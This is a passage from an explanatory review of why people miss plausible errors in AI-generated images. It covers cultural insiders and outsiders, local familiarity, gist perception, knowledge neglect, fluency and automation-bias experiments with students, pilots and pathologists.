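These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much expertise helps in choosing an image. A student who cannot judge the images and picks one of the four at random will get an accurate one 42% of the time. An expert will find an accurate one whenever the set contains any. Sets in which all four images are accurate account for about 31 of the 42 percentage points. Depending on how the remaining accurate images are spread over the other sets, between 46% and 75% of all sets contain at least one. Expertise could therefore raise the success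 rate only slightly, from 42% to 46%, or nearly double it, to 75%. An expert can also tell when all four images are wrong and try something else.

### When accuracy is not the aim

Some participants in *I Recall the Past* valued unexpected output as a source of inspiration and did not always aim for accuracy, so not every error they accepted was a failure. A person who keeps an inaccurate picture because it gives them an idea for a story is relying on it only for inspiration, which it can provide.

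Participants in other studies of design work also enjoyed being surprised. In *Generative AI as a Playful yet Offensive Tourist* (2025), participants used AI to alter pictures of urban places. One got a tunnel full of plants that differed from what they had expected, and said it "introduces ideas I never thought of". When another asked for people playing hide-and-seek and the image came back unchanged, she decided the people must be "hiding well".

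The joke is harmless because everyone could compare the altered picture with the original. It would be less harmless with a generated picture of a place the user does not know, because the user has no original to check and can explain away an odd detail just as readily, for example by assuming that a market with no crowd was pictured on a quiet day.

Surprising images are also safest early in a project, when a person will still change nearly everything. *InkIdeator* (2026) describes a tool that helps designers find ideas in Chinese paintings. One user in the paper's case studies learned from the generated images, then put his own thoughts and techniques into the final design. The researchers still worry that people could use such a tool to produce finished designs that misinterpret cultural symbols.

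In *Beyond Text* (2025), a museum educator asked the AI model Claude 3.5 for a simple design for a habitat on Mars, a place nobody has visited. It produced a rudimentary drawing with solar panels and radiation shielding. She liked it as a starting point for high-school students, and imagined one of them saying "I can make it look better". Looking better is the improvement a student can judge. Whether the shielding would protect anyone is a separate question, and a student could redraw the habitat beautifully without asking it. In this case the crudeness of the drawing probably helped, because it was so obviously unfinished. (Claude drew it by writing code, so it is a parallel to a generated image rather than an example of one.)

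Accuracy can also start to matter partway through a task. A designer who started out looking for a mood may end up with a picture that looks like a real place, and then caption it with that place's name. Because the picture hasn't changed, the designer may not think to inspect it again.

### What residents and teachers notice

Nobody seems to have repeated the heritage workshop. The closest thing to a larger test is a study of American cities, which Virginia Tech (2026) describes. Geospatial data scientist Junghwan Kim and colleagues used DALL-E 2, an OpenAI model even older than DALL-E 3, to make images of the college town of Blacksburg and the larger cities of Richmond, Virginia Beach and Washington, D.C. They asked 129 people to rate how realistic the images looked and how well they captured each city's identity.

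The two ratings were added to give a score from 2 to 10. Images of Blacksburg's landmarks averaged 5.0, while images of landmarks in the three larger cities averaged 7.07, according to ScienceBlog. The difference largely disappeared for more generic parts of a town, such as paths and districts. Images of Blacksburg showed oddly shaped buildings that match nothing in the town, and one had what looked like a lake in the corner. The university's buildings lacked Hokie Stone, the local rock that covers much of the real campus.

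People who had lived in Blacksburg for five years or more rated AI-generated images of the town significantly more harshly than newer residents did. Kim's explanation is that people who know a place better are more likely to notice what is wrong or missing. The fruit market example fits this explanation well, since the images of both places left out a distinctive feature but looked plausible overall.

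Long-term residents' harsher ratings could also reflect attachment to the town. People who have lived in a town for years are often fond of it, and may mark down a dull picture because they think the town deserves better. The researchers recruited largely through the university, and the sample was mostly young, so many of the newer residents were probably students who differed from the long-term residents in other ways. Harsh ratings are also a poor measure of error detection, because some people give low scores to accurate and inaccurate pictures alike. Only a test that includes both kinds of picture can distinguish general harshness from knowledge of the place. The participants also only judged images, and could not revise a prompt or try again.

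Teachers are a more worrying group because they make images for other people to learn from. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops in March 2025 with 22 public school educators on the Hawaiian island of Oʻahu. About 40% had used AI for tasks involving Hawaiian culture, including lesson materials and translation. Half said they had come across bias when using AI tools for education. One had found that AI images of Hawaiʻi always included people in hula skirts, even when the prompt didn't mention them.

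Another teacher caught ChatGPT mixing up two traditional stories about the hero Maui. The class had read the one about finding the Hawaiian islands, but ChatGPT's text described the one in which he gets the sun. The teacher noticed the error because they knew which story the class had read, and errors in pictures can be caught the same way.

These educators had relevant knowledge and a strong reason to use it, since Hawaiʻi requires its public schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture. They therefore resemble the heritage participants working with sites they knew. There is no comparison with teachers elsewhere, such as one in Ohio who generates a picture for a single lesson on Hawaiʻi. That teacher might also notice hula skirts if they appeared in every picture, but might take them as a sign that the generator had followed the request.

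Self-reports cannot fill this gap because, like the complaints on Reddit, they include only the errors that people noticed. A better method is to check the output directly, as *Beyond Text* did. Twelve New York educators, all self-described novices with language models, had 45 minutes to build learning materials with Claude. A researcher then examined every interactive item Claude had made and found some inaccurate information. The educators mostly worked on subjects they teach, though, so the study doesn't compare familiar subjects with unfamiliar ones.

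Knowing a place a little can make an error more convincing. Northeastern University's *Activating Engagement and Cognition with Student-Generated Historical Images and Artifacts* describes a class on Irish immigration to Boston in the 1850s. DALL-E drew a young immigrant girl on a pier with the Custom House clock tower behind her. The tower had not been built yet, which the class went on to discuss. Someone who had never seen Boston would have learned nothing from the tower, but someone who knew the modern city would have recognised it and might well have trusted the picture more because of it.

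### How to separate knowledge from motivation

The heritage workshop varied only familiarity with a place, so people's knowledge and their motivation to be accurate varied together. A crossed design would vary the two separately, giving some people a strong reason to be accurate about a place they don't know and others little reason to be accurate about a place they know.

The researchers could recruit people from two cities and have everyone generate images of one site in each. Each site would then be familiar to only half of the participants, so the result could no longer come from the generator drawing one city better than the other. Half of the participants would make pictures for a guidebook and earn a bonus for every correct detail, while the other half would make posters and earn a bonus for visual appeal.

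*Expertise elevates AI usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) shows that assigning the goal in this way is practical. Professional artists and laypeople used a generator for two separate tasks, accurate copying and coming up with divergent ideas. The artists did slightly better at both. The experiment tested skill with pictures, so it provides little evidence about knowledge of a place, but it separates the wish for accuracy from the wish for novelty, which the heritage workshop could not do.

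At the end, each participant would mark everything they thought was wrong in their final picture, including faults they had left unfixed. Locals would then check the picture against a list of criteria, as Johnson and colleagues did for sarees and snake boats. Comparing the two results would separate the errors people missed from those they noticed and left in. Because different prompts produce different pictures, everyone should also inspect a common set, some accurate and some with known errors. This would distinguish people who can detect errors from those who find fault with every picture.

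The two explanations predict different results:

| If the gap comes mainly from | When everyone earns a bonus for accuracy | In the final marking |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The gap between familiar and unfamiliar sites remains | People mark fewer of the errors at unfamiliar sites |
| Motivation | The gap shrinks or disappears | People mark as many errors at both, but had fixed fewer at unfamiliar sites |

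Studies should measure familiarity with a short quiz, because living in a country is only a rough indicator of what a person knows about it. When *Back to the Communities* had a Swiss group rate images of Switzerland, some of the images showed Bavarian lederhosen as Swiss dress. The one Swiss German in the group consistently gave these images lower scores than the others. Counting the whole group as familiar with Switzerland would have made the effect of familiarity harder to detect.

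The experiment would also need more people. A study that counted only participants who stand out on one site or the other would need about 80 participants in total for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. This assumes that about a quarter of participants stand out, as in the workshop, and that the true split among them is four to one in favour of the familiar site. Counting missed errors for every participant would use the data better and might allow a smaller sample, but comparing the two goals would require a larger one again.

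Even then, the result could be hard to interpret because a motivated outsider can look things up. If the researchers allow web searches, the bonus for accuracy will increase outsiders' knowledge somewhat as well as their effort, and the gap may shrink for both reasons. If they forbid searches, they will measure what people can see unaided, which is easier to interpret but less like ordinary life. The best solution is probably to run the study both ways and record who searches, because an outsider who doesn't know that anything is wrong may not think of searching.

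## What do people from a culture see in generated images that outsiders miss?

People who know a culture notice when a generated image combines real things in the wrong way, such as a local man in a neighbouring country's costume, or boats on water where nobody goes boating. An outsider can check whether a tower has the right shape, but few would think to ask about the boats. In several workshops, insiders found such errors. There is less evidence that outsiders miss them, and much of it is the opinion of insiders.

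### More than getting the landmark right

For *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 15 people from India, 11 from Pakistan and 11 from Sri Lanka. Each participant wrote prompts about things they knew, for example by combining an identity with a local landmark or event. A researcher generated the images, and participants commented on them alone before discussing them in four-hour group sessions. The researchers left "good representation" undefined to learn what participants would look for.

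The word "thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink records that one eye closed, while a thick description explains what the wink meant. Qadri and colleagues think most tests of generated images are thin because they check whether the right objects are present. Their participants judged images along five dimensions.

| Dimension | What participants asked | Example | Local knowledge needed |
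|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Does this particular thing look as it really does? | Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower has the wrong form | Little, since a photograph settles it |
| Missingness | Is something absent that belongs to the place? | Pictures of Sri Lanka never include a beach, post office or railway station | Some, to know what to expect |
| Specificity | Does it show this group or a related one? | Saris look northern Indian, not Marathi | A good deal, to tell close variants apart |
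| Coherence | Do the parts belong together in this place and time? | Tamil clothes and Chinese-looking lanterns at the Sinhalese new year | A lot, including customs that people rarely write down |
| Connotation | What does the picture imply about these people? | Every man in Pakistan has a beard | A lot, including how others already see the culture |

Qadri and colleagues found that judging incorrectness took the least cultural knowledge and was almost pattern recognition, while judging coherence and connotation took more. The ratings for missingness and specificity are inferences from the examples.

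Errors of coherence are probably the hardest for an outsider to check. A participant in Pakistan objected to an image of women wearing jewellery at a Press Club, because women go there to protest and these women looked as if they had come for a picnic. An Indian participant objected to people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship. The building, the boats and the jewellery may all look right, but the mistake is in what people are doing there. That is hard to look up, because photographs of a gurdwara without boats don't prove that nobody boats there.

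An image search can also make an error look correct. One Indian participant said that covering the head used to be part of Punjabi culture, but that they hadn't seen any village woman do it nowadays. A user who looked for photographs of Punjabi villages might find many, some decades old, that show women with covered heads, and conclude that the generated image was accurate.

Missingness and connotation often can't be seen in a single picture. One picture of Sri Lanka without a beach is fine, and so is one picture of a bearded man in Pakistan. The participant who complained about the beards was looking at a whole set, and pointed out that another man in the workshop had no beard and that his own was small. Users can't see this pattern if they make only one image, and if they make several, they may see it and take it for a fact about Pakistan.

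Participants sometimes disagreed about what a picture should imply. In the Pakistani workshop, some wanted fewer traditional clothes, which they thought made the country look backward, while another replied that many women do dress that way. One participant said that officials would want the best images of Pakistan, "but we want to have stray cats and [electricity] poles".

### Real things from the country next door

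People from a culture often notice when a generated image of it includes elements of a neighbouring culture. For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues held focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. Participants suggested subjects, and the researchers showed them images from four models of the time.

Bangladeshi participants found that prompts about women in saris produced Indian-looking patterns and styling. An image for Bangladesh's Language Day, which honours the Bengali language, contained Hindi text. Images of the country's Liberation War showed soldiers in turbans, which one participant thought made them look like the Indian army. Images of buildings from South Asia's Mughal empire looked Ottoman, Middle Eastern or East Asian. For "Heer Ranjha", a love story about a couple from rural Punjab, DALL-E drew a man who looked like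 a monarch, although Ranjha comes from a farming family, and left out Heer, the woman in the couple.

People from a culture can notice when a generated image mixes in elements from other cultures. In *Back to the Communities*, which used Google's Gemini in 2025, evaluators from Kazakhstan found an outfit that mixed Kazakh, Uzbek and Russian elements, and Korean evaluators found Chinese and Japanese elements in images of South Korea. The researchers concluded that such mixing can be hard to detect for people who aren't close to the culture.

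Outsiders probably miss these errors because their own idea of the region mixes its cultures in the same way. Someone who can't tell Uzbek dress from Kazakh dress has a general idea of Central Asian clothing, and the picture fits it.

Users can still check some of these errors easily. They can identify Hindi text with a translation app, and learn from a plot summary of *Heer Ranjha* to expect two people. It is much harder to look up whether a sari's styling is Bangladeshi or Indian, because a user first has to know which features differ.

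### "There's a vibe"

Insiders often sensed that an image was wrong before they could say why. When Qadri and colleagues asked for reasons, participants sometimes answered that "there's a vibe" or "there's an energy". In *Back to the Communities*, a Swiss participant called the images "kind of off" and unsettling, but couldn't describe what was wrong. When groups later scored images of their own countries, they mostly gave middling coherence ratings to images that had few obvious faults but did not look quite like home.

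Participants in the South Asian workshops drew on details such as how people sit in a particular room, which birds fly above a particular mosque, and the potholes in a street. People absorb such details by being there rather than learning them as rules, so they can recognise a mismatch without being able to say what is wrong, much as native speakers can hear that a sentence is wrong without knowing the grammar. The error is even harder to identify in blended images because it may consist of slight differences in several parts of the picture.

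However, an image can make someone uneasy without containing a cultural error. The Swiss participant wondered whether she was biased because she knew the images were AI-generated. Waxy skin and film-poster lighting can also make a picture unsettling, whatever country it shows.

Insiders can get better at naming what they sense. One Sri Lankan participant said that five people looking at the same image would each point out something different, and that after discussing it they would all "have a more keen eye" the next time. The evaluators in *Back to the Communities* also wrote down what an image should and shouldn't include before they judged it. This makes omissions easier to notice, because a person who has written "railway station" on a list will look for one.

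Qadri and colleagues argue that some of this knowledge can't be written into a rubric. They are probably right about some of it, but the checklists that Johnson and colleagues built from community workshops captured enough that most of the images they tested failed. If a user asks a knowledgeable friend for help and the friend can say only that the picture feels wrong, the user has a reason to be careful but no way to improve the prompt.

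### Three Swiss evaluators and some Bavarian clothes

The Swiss group in *Back to the Communities* split over Bavarian clothes, which shows that nationality is only a rough guide to what people know. The group's scores show how easily a study can miss such a split.

The researchers used Gemini to generate 312 images, with three images for each of 13 prompts per country. The eight countries were Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. The subjects included a breakfast, a school, a landmark and a birthday party. Members of the research team and 16 outside evaluators from the same countries evaluated the images of their own cultures.

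One image of "a person in Switzerland" showed Bavarian dress. The two French-speaking evaluators, one of them a member of the research team, scored its coherence at 5 and 4 out of 5, while the German speaker gave it 1. The researchers suggest that the French speakers were less familiar with the dress of central Switzerland and southern Germany.

The three scores average 3.3, which looks like mild approval, and a majority vote would have passed the image too.

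To measure how well the evaluators in each group agreed, the researchers used a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means that people disagreed more than they would by chance. The Swiss group's alpha for coherence was −0.26. Its average across all seven questions was 0.29, but this is misleading because it includes two perfect scores. The Swiss evaluators all said that every image contained a stereotype and that none was demeaning. Without those two questions, the average falls to 0.01.

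High agreement wouldn't have meant the group was right, either. If the third evaluator had also been a French speaker, all three might have accepted the Bavarian clothes. Average agreement was highest in the Pakistani group (0.53) and the Irish group (0.42), and both consisted of women in the same age range. They may have agreed because they knew the same things, but people with similar lives can also miss the same errors.

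The workshop by Qadri and colleagues revealed gaps of this kind in Pakistan. One participant described ten days of celebrations for the festival of Nauroz in Skardu, in the country's north, including a contest in which people try not to break their eggs. A second celebrated it differently, with music and sports. A third had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. If a researcher asked this third person to check an image of Nauroz in Skardu, the researcher would record a Pakistani evaluator judging a Pakistani festival, even though that evaluator was an outsider to it.

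Insiders sometimes disagree for reasons other than a gap in knowledge. In *Back to the Communities*, the youngest Korean evaluator found several images demeaning because they gave people double eyelids, a feature associated with pressure to look a certain way, while two 57-year-old evaluators did not. In the Nigerian group, two men did not find a picture of a person in Nigeria demeaning, but the only woman, who was also the only evaluator in the group still living there, did.

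The Swiss case is different because the disagreement is about a fact. The French speakers would probably change their scores if they saw photographs of Swiss and Bavarian dress. The Korean evaluators could all see the eyelids, so more information about Korea might not bring them closer to agreement. A study that counts both cases as "insiders disagree" will make cultural knowledge look less reliable than it is.

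### What if the insider has never heard of it?

In CuRe, the project that tested the banku dumplings, Rege and colleagues surveyed people about 300 cultural artefacts, such as dishes, hats, buildings and festivals, as drawn by three image models. For each artefact and model, they hired three people with the matching nationality, which produced 2,700 completed surveys. Besides matching nationality, they asked whether each person identified with the country's culture and had heard of the artefact before the survey. Anyone who said they had heard of the artefact had to describe it in a sentence or two.

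These answers could show whether familiarity changes how people rate an image, but the survey analysis doesn't make that comparison. It breaks the ratings down by model, continent, and whether the artefact comes from the Global North or the Global South.

The researchers describe one case in which raters were unfamiliar with the artefact, *Zwölf Glaubensartikel* (German for "twelve articles of faith"). Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew what one rater took for a forest seen from above. The raters gave the image an average of 4.7 out of 5 for cultural representativeness, and one explained that the vegetation could plausibly grow in their country.

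The 4.7 only measures how likely the raters thought they were to find the thing in the image in their country, and a forest is easy to find. Whether the image showed the named artefact was a separate question. Still, the raters probably reasoned much as a user who doesn't know the subject would. Without any specific knowledge, they judged the picture by whether it looked generally right for the place.

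The survey's design would also make the effect of familiarity look smaller than it is. Before rating how well an image represented their culture, all respondents compared it with four real photographs of the artefact, so even those who had never heard of it had just seen what it looks like. Ordinary users don't see such photographs unless they look for them.

The scores also don't reliably show who noticed an error. Two Norwegians rated an image of a *Hardangerbunad*, a traditional costume. Both wrote that the picture showed mountains and fjords but no costume, yet one gave it 1 and the other 5. Two Indonesians noticed the wrong topping on a pastry called *kue nastar*, and they too gave scores of 1 and 5. Another rater praised a picture of cowboy hats as accurate but gave it the lowest score, apparently after misreading the scale.

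The written comments are more useful. Rege and colleagues asked every rater which details made the image accurate or inaccurate. Someone with access to the responses could count the errors each person named, and compare people who knew the artefact with people of the same nationality who didn't. That would come closer to testing knowledge than comparing countries does.

### Do outsiders mistake stereotypes for the truth?

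Participants in the workshops by Qadri and colleagues warned that outsiders might accept harmful stereotypes as accurate portrayals. One participant said that he already had a biased view of Africa and would evaluate images of it accordingly. This is plausible, but the workshops could not confirm it because all the participants were evaluating images of their own culture.

Evaluators in *Back to the Communities* reported stereotypes in nearly 75% of the images. Gemini generated rural scenes and poorer people even when the prompt named Kampala, Uganda's capital, and it filled Irish birthday parties with shamrocks and leprechaun hats. An Irish viewer would find the hats ridiculous, but someone who knows Ireland only from St Patrick's Day might think the images were accurate.

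*Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2024) provides the most direct comparison. People inside and outside a region judged whether the objects and backgrounds in real and generated images were representative of it. Outsiders tended to accept stereotypes more often than insiders did. Insiders were often more willing to accept objects and backgrounds with few distinctive local features.

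This suggests that outsiders may accept a picture with exaggerated local details and reject an accurate picture of an ordinary street because it looks like it could be anywhere.

With real photographs, insiders tended to find both the object and the background more representative than outsiders did, but with generated images the pattern was "more mixed". This may be because insiders gave more credit to ordinary details and less to stereotypes, and generated images contain both. The comparison is also about representativeness, which differs from accuracy. A picture of a thatched hut can accurately show a house in Uganda without representing how most people in Kampala live.

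Other comparisons show that culture affects judgement without showing who is right. *Jury Duty* (2026) found that groups of raters from different cultures agreed on what images from Gemini 3 Pro Image depicted, but their evaluations of the images were almost unrelated (correlation −0.12). This disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that one group noticed an error the other missed.

Nobody seems to have shown the same generated images to insiders and outsiders and counted the errors each group found. Such a count would give the share of details about which a viewer knows the truth, a number that was invented for the earlier worked example. It would also show whether the gap between the groups is large enough to matter. Outsiders might find nearly as many errors as insiders in a picture of a school but hardly any in a picture of a religious festival.

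A study comparing insiders with outsiders would need more than a handful of people, because individual judgements vary so much. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), which covers 3,637 images of subjects such as greetings, religion and family life, the raters had alphas between 0.28 and 0.36, meaning they disagreed about two-thirds as much as they would have by chance. With only two or three people in each group, differences between individuals could easily hide a real difference between insiders and outsiders.

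*CulturalFrames* also separates failures to meet explicit expectations from failures to meet implicit ones. If a prompt asks for two people greeting each other and the image shows one, anyone can see the error. If the image shows two people shaking hands where they would normally bow, a viewer has to know the custom to notice. If local knowledge makes the difference, insiders and outsiders should catch about the same number of explicit errors, and insiders should catch more of the implicit ones. If insiders report more errors of both kinds, they may just be stricter about pictures of their own culture.

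## Why do plausible errors go unnoticed?

Plausible errors go unnoticed mainly because the viewer doesn't know what the subject should look like. Haste, trust in machines and reluctance to check also matter, but only when the viewer could have caught the error, from memory or by looking it up. Most experiments on these causes used tables, cockpit gauges, mazes or tissue samples rather than generated images, and some causes carry over to images much better than others.

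### Nothing to compare the picture with

The clearest numbers on how missing knowledge affects people's ability to notice errors come from a task without images. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a suggestion such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions such as business travel.) The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and included errors of the kinds that language models make in this task.

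Participants caught the error 82% of the time when the suggestion had the wrong digits, about 77% of the time when it gave a real number from the wrong year or category, and 31% of the time when spotting the error required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions.

Trust in AI can't explain this gap, because every suggestion had the same AI label. Laziness can't easily explain it either, since the same people checked all the tables. They spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones, so nothing about the wrong ones seems to have made them take longer.

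Missing knowledge also led participants to make the opposite mistake and reject a correct suggestion. Only 21% accepted it, because recognising that it was correct required knowing that companies can count the emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. An outsider who rejects an accurate picture of a foreign breakfast because it has no bacon makes the same mistake.

Ten tables is a small sample, so part of the gap between 82% and 31% may come from the particular tables that contained each error. But Beck and colleagues printed the rules at the bottom of every screen, and participants still missed about seven in ten conceptual errors. Someone looking at a generated snake boat has no such list, so the effect of missing knowledge is probably at least as large for images.

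### The gist comes before the details

People grasp the gist of a scene very quickly. In a 1996 experiment, Simon Thorpe and colleagues flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked whether each contained an animal. People were right about 94% of the time. A glance that short is enough to recognise a dog but not to count its toes, yet a viewer who has the gist may feel they have seen the whole picture.

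Robbins (2025), in *Cognitive psychologist explains why AI images fool so many people*, describes repeatedly seeing AI pictures on social media of tiny houses with staircases to nowhere and sinks inside sinks. Commenters admired the designs and rarely mentioned the faults. Robbins compares attention to a zoom lens, which takes in either the whole scene or a small part of it in detail, and suggests that people mostly stay zoomed out while scrolling. This is an expert's interpretation, not an experimental result. Robbins also suspects that many commenters didn't care about the faults, and comments alone can't rule that out.

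People who look carefully for one thing can also miss another, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In a 2013 study by Trafton Drew and colleagues, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla to the last scan, and 20 of the radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. A user who checks that a saree has a gold border, or that a cathedral is in the picture, may likewise miss an error they weren't checking for.

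The best evidence on generated images comes from a website experiment by Kamali and colleagues, in which people could tell more accurately whether an image was AI-generated when they had longer to look. More time should also help people notice false content, provided they are familiar with the object shown.

Image generators also tend to get the parts people see first right, such as the layout of a scientific figure. If the same is true of everyday pictures, people who only glance at one will mostly see what the model does well.

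Gist perception explains only why people miss errors they would recognise if they looked carefully. Even with a careful look, an outsider would miss most errors that take knowledge of the subject to spot.

### Overlooking what one already knows

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. The psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described this effect, now called the Moses illusion, in 1981. Knowledge neglect is the general tendency to let an error pass despite knowing better.

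Many people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. The usual explanation is that people check a sentence only for a rough fit. Moses fits well enough because he, like Noah, is a bearded man from the Old Testament with a connection to water. People notice the error when the question names Richard Nixon instead.

Image generators readily produce details that are wrong but roughly fit the subject, such as Chinese-looking lanterns at a Sinhalese new year or Hindi text in an image for Bangladesh's Language Day. These errors are like the one in the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" People often miss that it should be Noah, but they notice the error if the name is Nixon. Similarly, a person who knows that Bangladesh's main language is Bengali might still miss the Hindi text, because it looks like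 South Asian writing and the picture is about a South Asian country.

The classic experiments use written questions, so the results may differ for pictures. A picture version could show the ark with a man on deck holding two stone tablets. The illusion might be weaker because the tablets stay in view. It might also be stronger, because people have to read the name in a question but don't have to look at the man's hands. Much would depend on the task. Someone choosing a picture for a slide about floods will check that it has a boat, animals and water, and may never ask who the man is.

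Beck and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much such lapses matter compared with missing knowledge. Participants missed 18% of the wrong digits, which anyone could catch by comparing two numbers, and 69% of the conceptual errors. If inattention and neglect cause misses at about the same rate for both kinds of error, they account for roughly 18 of those 69 percentage points, and the other 51 come mostly from not understanding the rules. This assumption is crude, since people may also pay less attention to things they find confusing.

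Researchers can ask people about the relevant fact afterwards to tell whether they missed an error because they didn't know the fact or because they didn't use it. Someone who accepts Hindi text in an image of Bangladesh, but later correctly says that people there mostly speak Bengali, knew the fact and did not use it.

### Does polish pass for accuracy?

In a human illustrator's work, a high finish is some evidence of accuracy. Someone who draws every rivet on a helmet has probably looked at a helmet, and a publisher who pays for a detailed anatomical plate will often pay an expert to check it. An image generator can draw rivets as crisply in the wrong places as in the right ones, so its finish doesn't indicate accuracy. In the audit of head anatomy by Haider and colleagues, even the best drawings scored higher for looks than for anatomical detail, so a student who judged them by their looks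 would have overestimated their accuracy.

It is less certain whether people judge accuracy this way. Research on fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in, offers some support. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements about which country a town is in, printed in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read, though the effect was small. A sharp, well-lit picture is also easy to take in, so people may be more likely to think it accurate. But a finding about the colour of text may not apply to the finish of a picture.

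Polish can also make viewers suspicious if they have learned to associate waxy skin and film-poster lighting with AI. People who admire a picture don't necessarily believe it. The commenters who liked the tiny houses may have had no opinion about whether anyone could live in them.

Researchers could directly test whether people treat polish as a sign of accuracy by presenting the same incorrect drawing of a heart as a pencil sketch and as a glossy medical plate, then asking people to mark the mistakes. If people rely on polish, they should accept more of the mistakes in the plate. The effect should be largest for people who don't know the anatomy, because a cardiologist can judge the valves directly and has little need to rely on polish.

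### Following the machine

Of these causes, automation bias has the strongest tradition of experiments, which began in simulated cockpits. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching several gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that alerted them when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, and indicated which button to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were.

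The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events that needed a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave instructions that contradicted the gauges or the map, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

Everyone had learned to read the gauges, and the students without an aid caught nearly everything, so ignorance does not explain these errors. Exaggerated trust doesn't explain them well either, because students with the aid underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. They also did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. So an aid can improve a person's work and still cause mistakes that the person would not have made alone.

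In a second experiment, Skitka found no difference in either kind of error when a partner shared the monitoring, when students were told they must verify what the aid told them, or when the word "Verify" appeared next to each of its instructions. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed fewer of the aid's wrong instructions, 2.59 out of six instead of 3.84, but missed just as many events.

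Professional pilots make such errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers' attempt to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect, so conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. If the same thing happens with images, asking users later whether a picture looked right will not reliably show what they inspected.

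The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that people become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A teacher who needs six pictures, a quiz and a reading list by Monday is in this position, unlike someone who spends an evening perfecting a single image.

#### An experiment with pathologists

Newer experiments have found automation bias in experts who work with images. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images of stained tissue. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with estimates from an AI system. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

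Experts made 560 estimates with AI help, and in 67 of them they switched sides to agree with the AI. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases, but in the other 38, about 7% of all the estimates, an expert who had been right without the AI became wrong. On average, the experts' estimates were still closer to the truth with the AI's help than without it.

This measure is useful because it separates bias from ignorance for each person and each image, since the expert had already given the right answer. But the 7% figure understates how often experts made this error when it was possible, because the 560 estimates include many cases where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong to begin with. The figure may also overstate the AI's influence. People who estimate a percentage twice for the same image will sometimes land on different sides of a threshold without any advice. The experiment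 had no group that repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 switches may be ordinary variation.

Experts made 19 of these switches with a ten-second countdown and 19 without one, but time pressure increased the average error in their wrong estimates from 19 to 28 percentage points. Experts with more years of experience relied less on the AI.

#### What carries over to generated images

In the cockpit and pathology experiments, the screen showed evidence that the machine was wrong. Students could look at the gauge, and pathologists could look at the cells. With a generated image, the machine's advice is usually also the only evidence the user has about whether that advice is good. An outsider who accepts a generic dumpling as banku has no contrary information to discount.

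Automation bias can still make such a user less likely to look for a reference photograph. It can also affect people who know something but doubt themselves. Someone who vaguely remembers signs on the roof of the fruit market might see a picture without them and decide that their memory is wrong. The pathologists' switches are a good model for this second case, although the pathologists had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which image users rarely do.

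Attitudes to AI also seem to matter. Among participants in the emissions experiment who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those who viewed AI and automation more favourably let more errors pass, even after Beck and colleagues accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. This is a correlation, and people who like AI may differ from sceptics in other ways, but automation bias would produce the same pattern. Bengio and colleagues cite the finding among the evidence that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and add that the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

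### Studies that found little bias

Not every study finds automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed experiments with explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for their recommendations. Nine studies found evidence of automation bias and four did not. (The counts are approximate, since the list of nine includes one study twice and the breakdown by type adds up to ten.)

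Of the ten studies that found the bias, five tested paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two tested people with relevant training, but on tasks unlike their normal work. The other three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of the bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on realistic tasks.

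Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no reason to review the recommendations properly. That is plausible, but experts doing their own work both care more about the answer and know more about the subject than online workers do, so either could explain the difference. The heritage workshop's comparison of familiar and unfamiliar sites had the same problem. If knowledge made the difference, some of what these studies recorded as automation bias was ignorance, because a person who can't predict reoffending has little choice but to accept the machine's recommendation.

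The review is more reassuring about an anatomist who uses generated images to illustrate a lecture than about a student who uses them to illustrate an essay on anatomy. The student may know about as little anatomy as an online worker, even if the essay matters a great deal to them.

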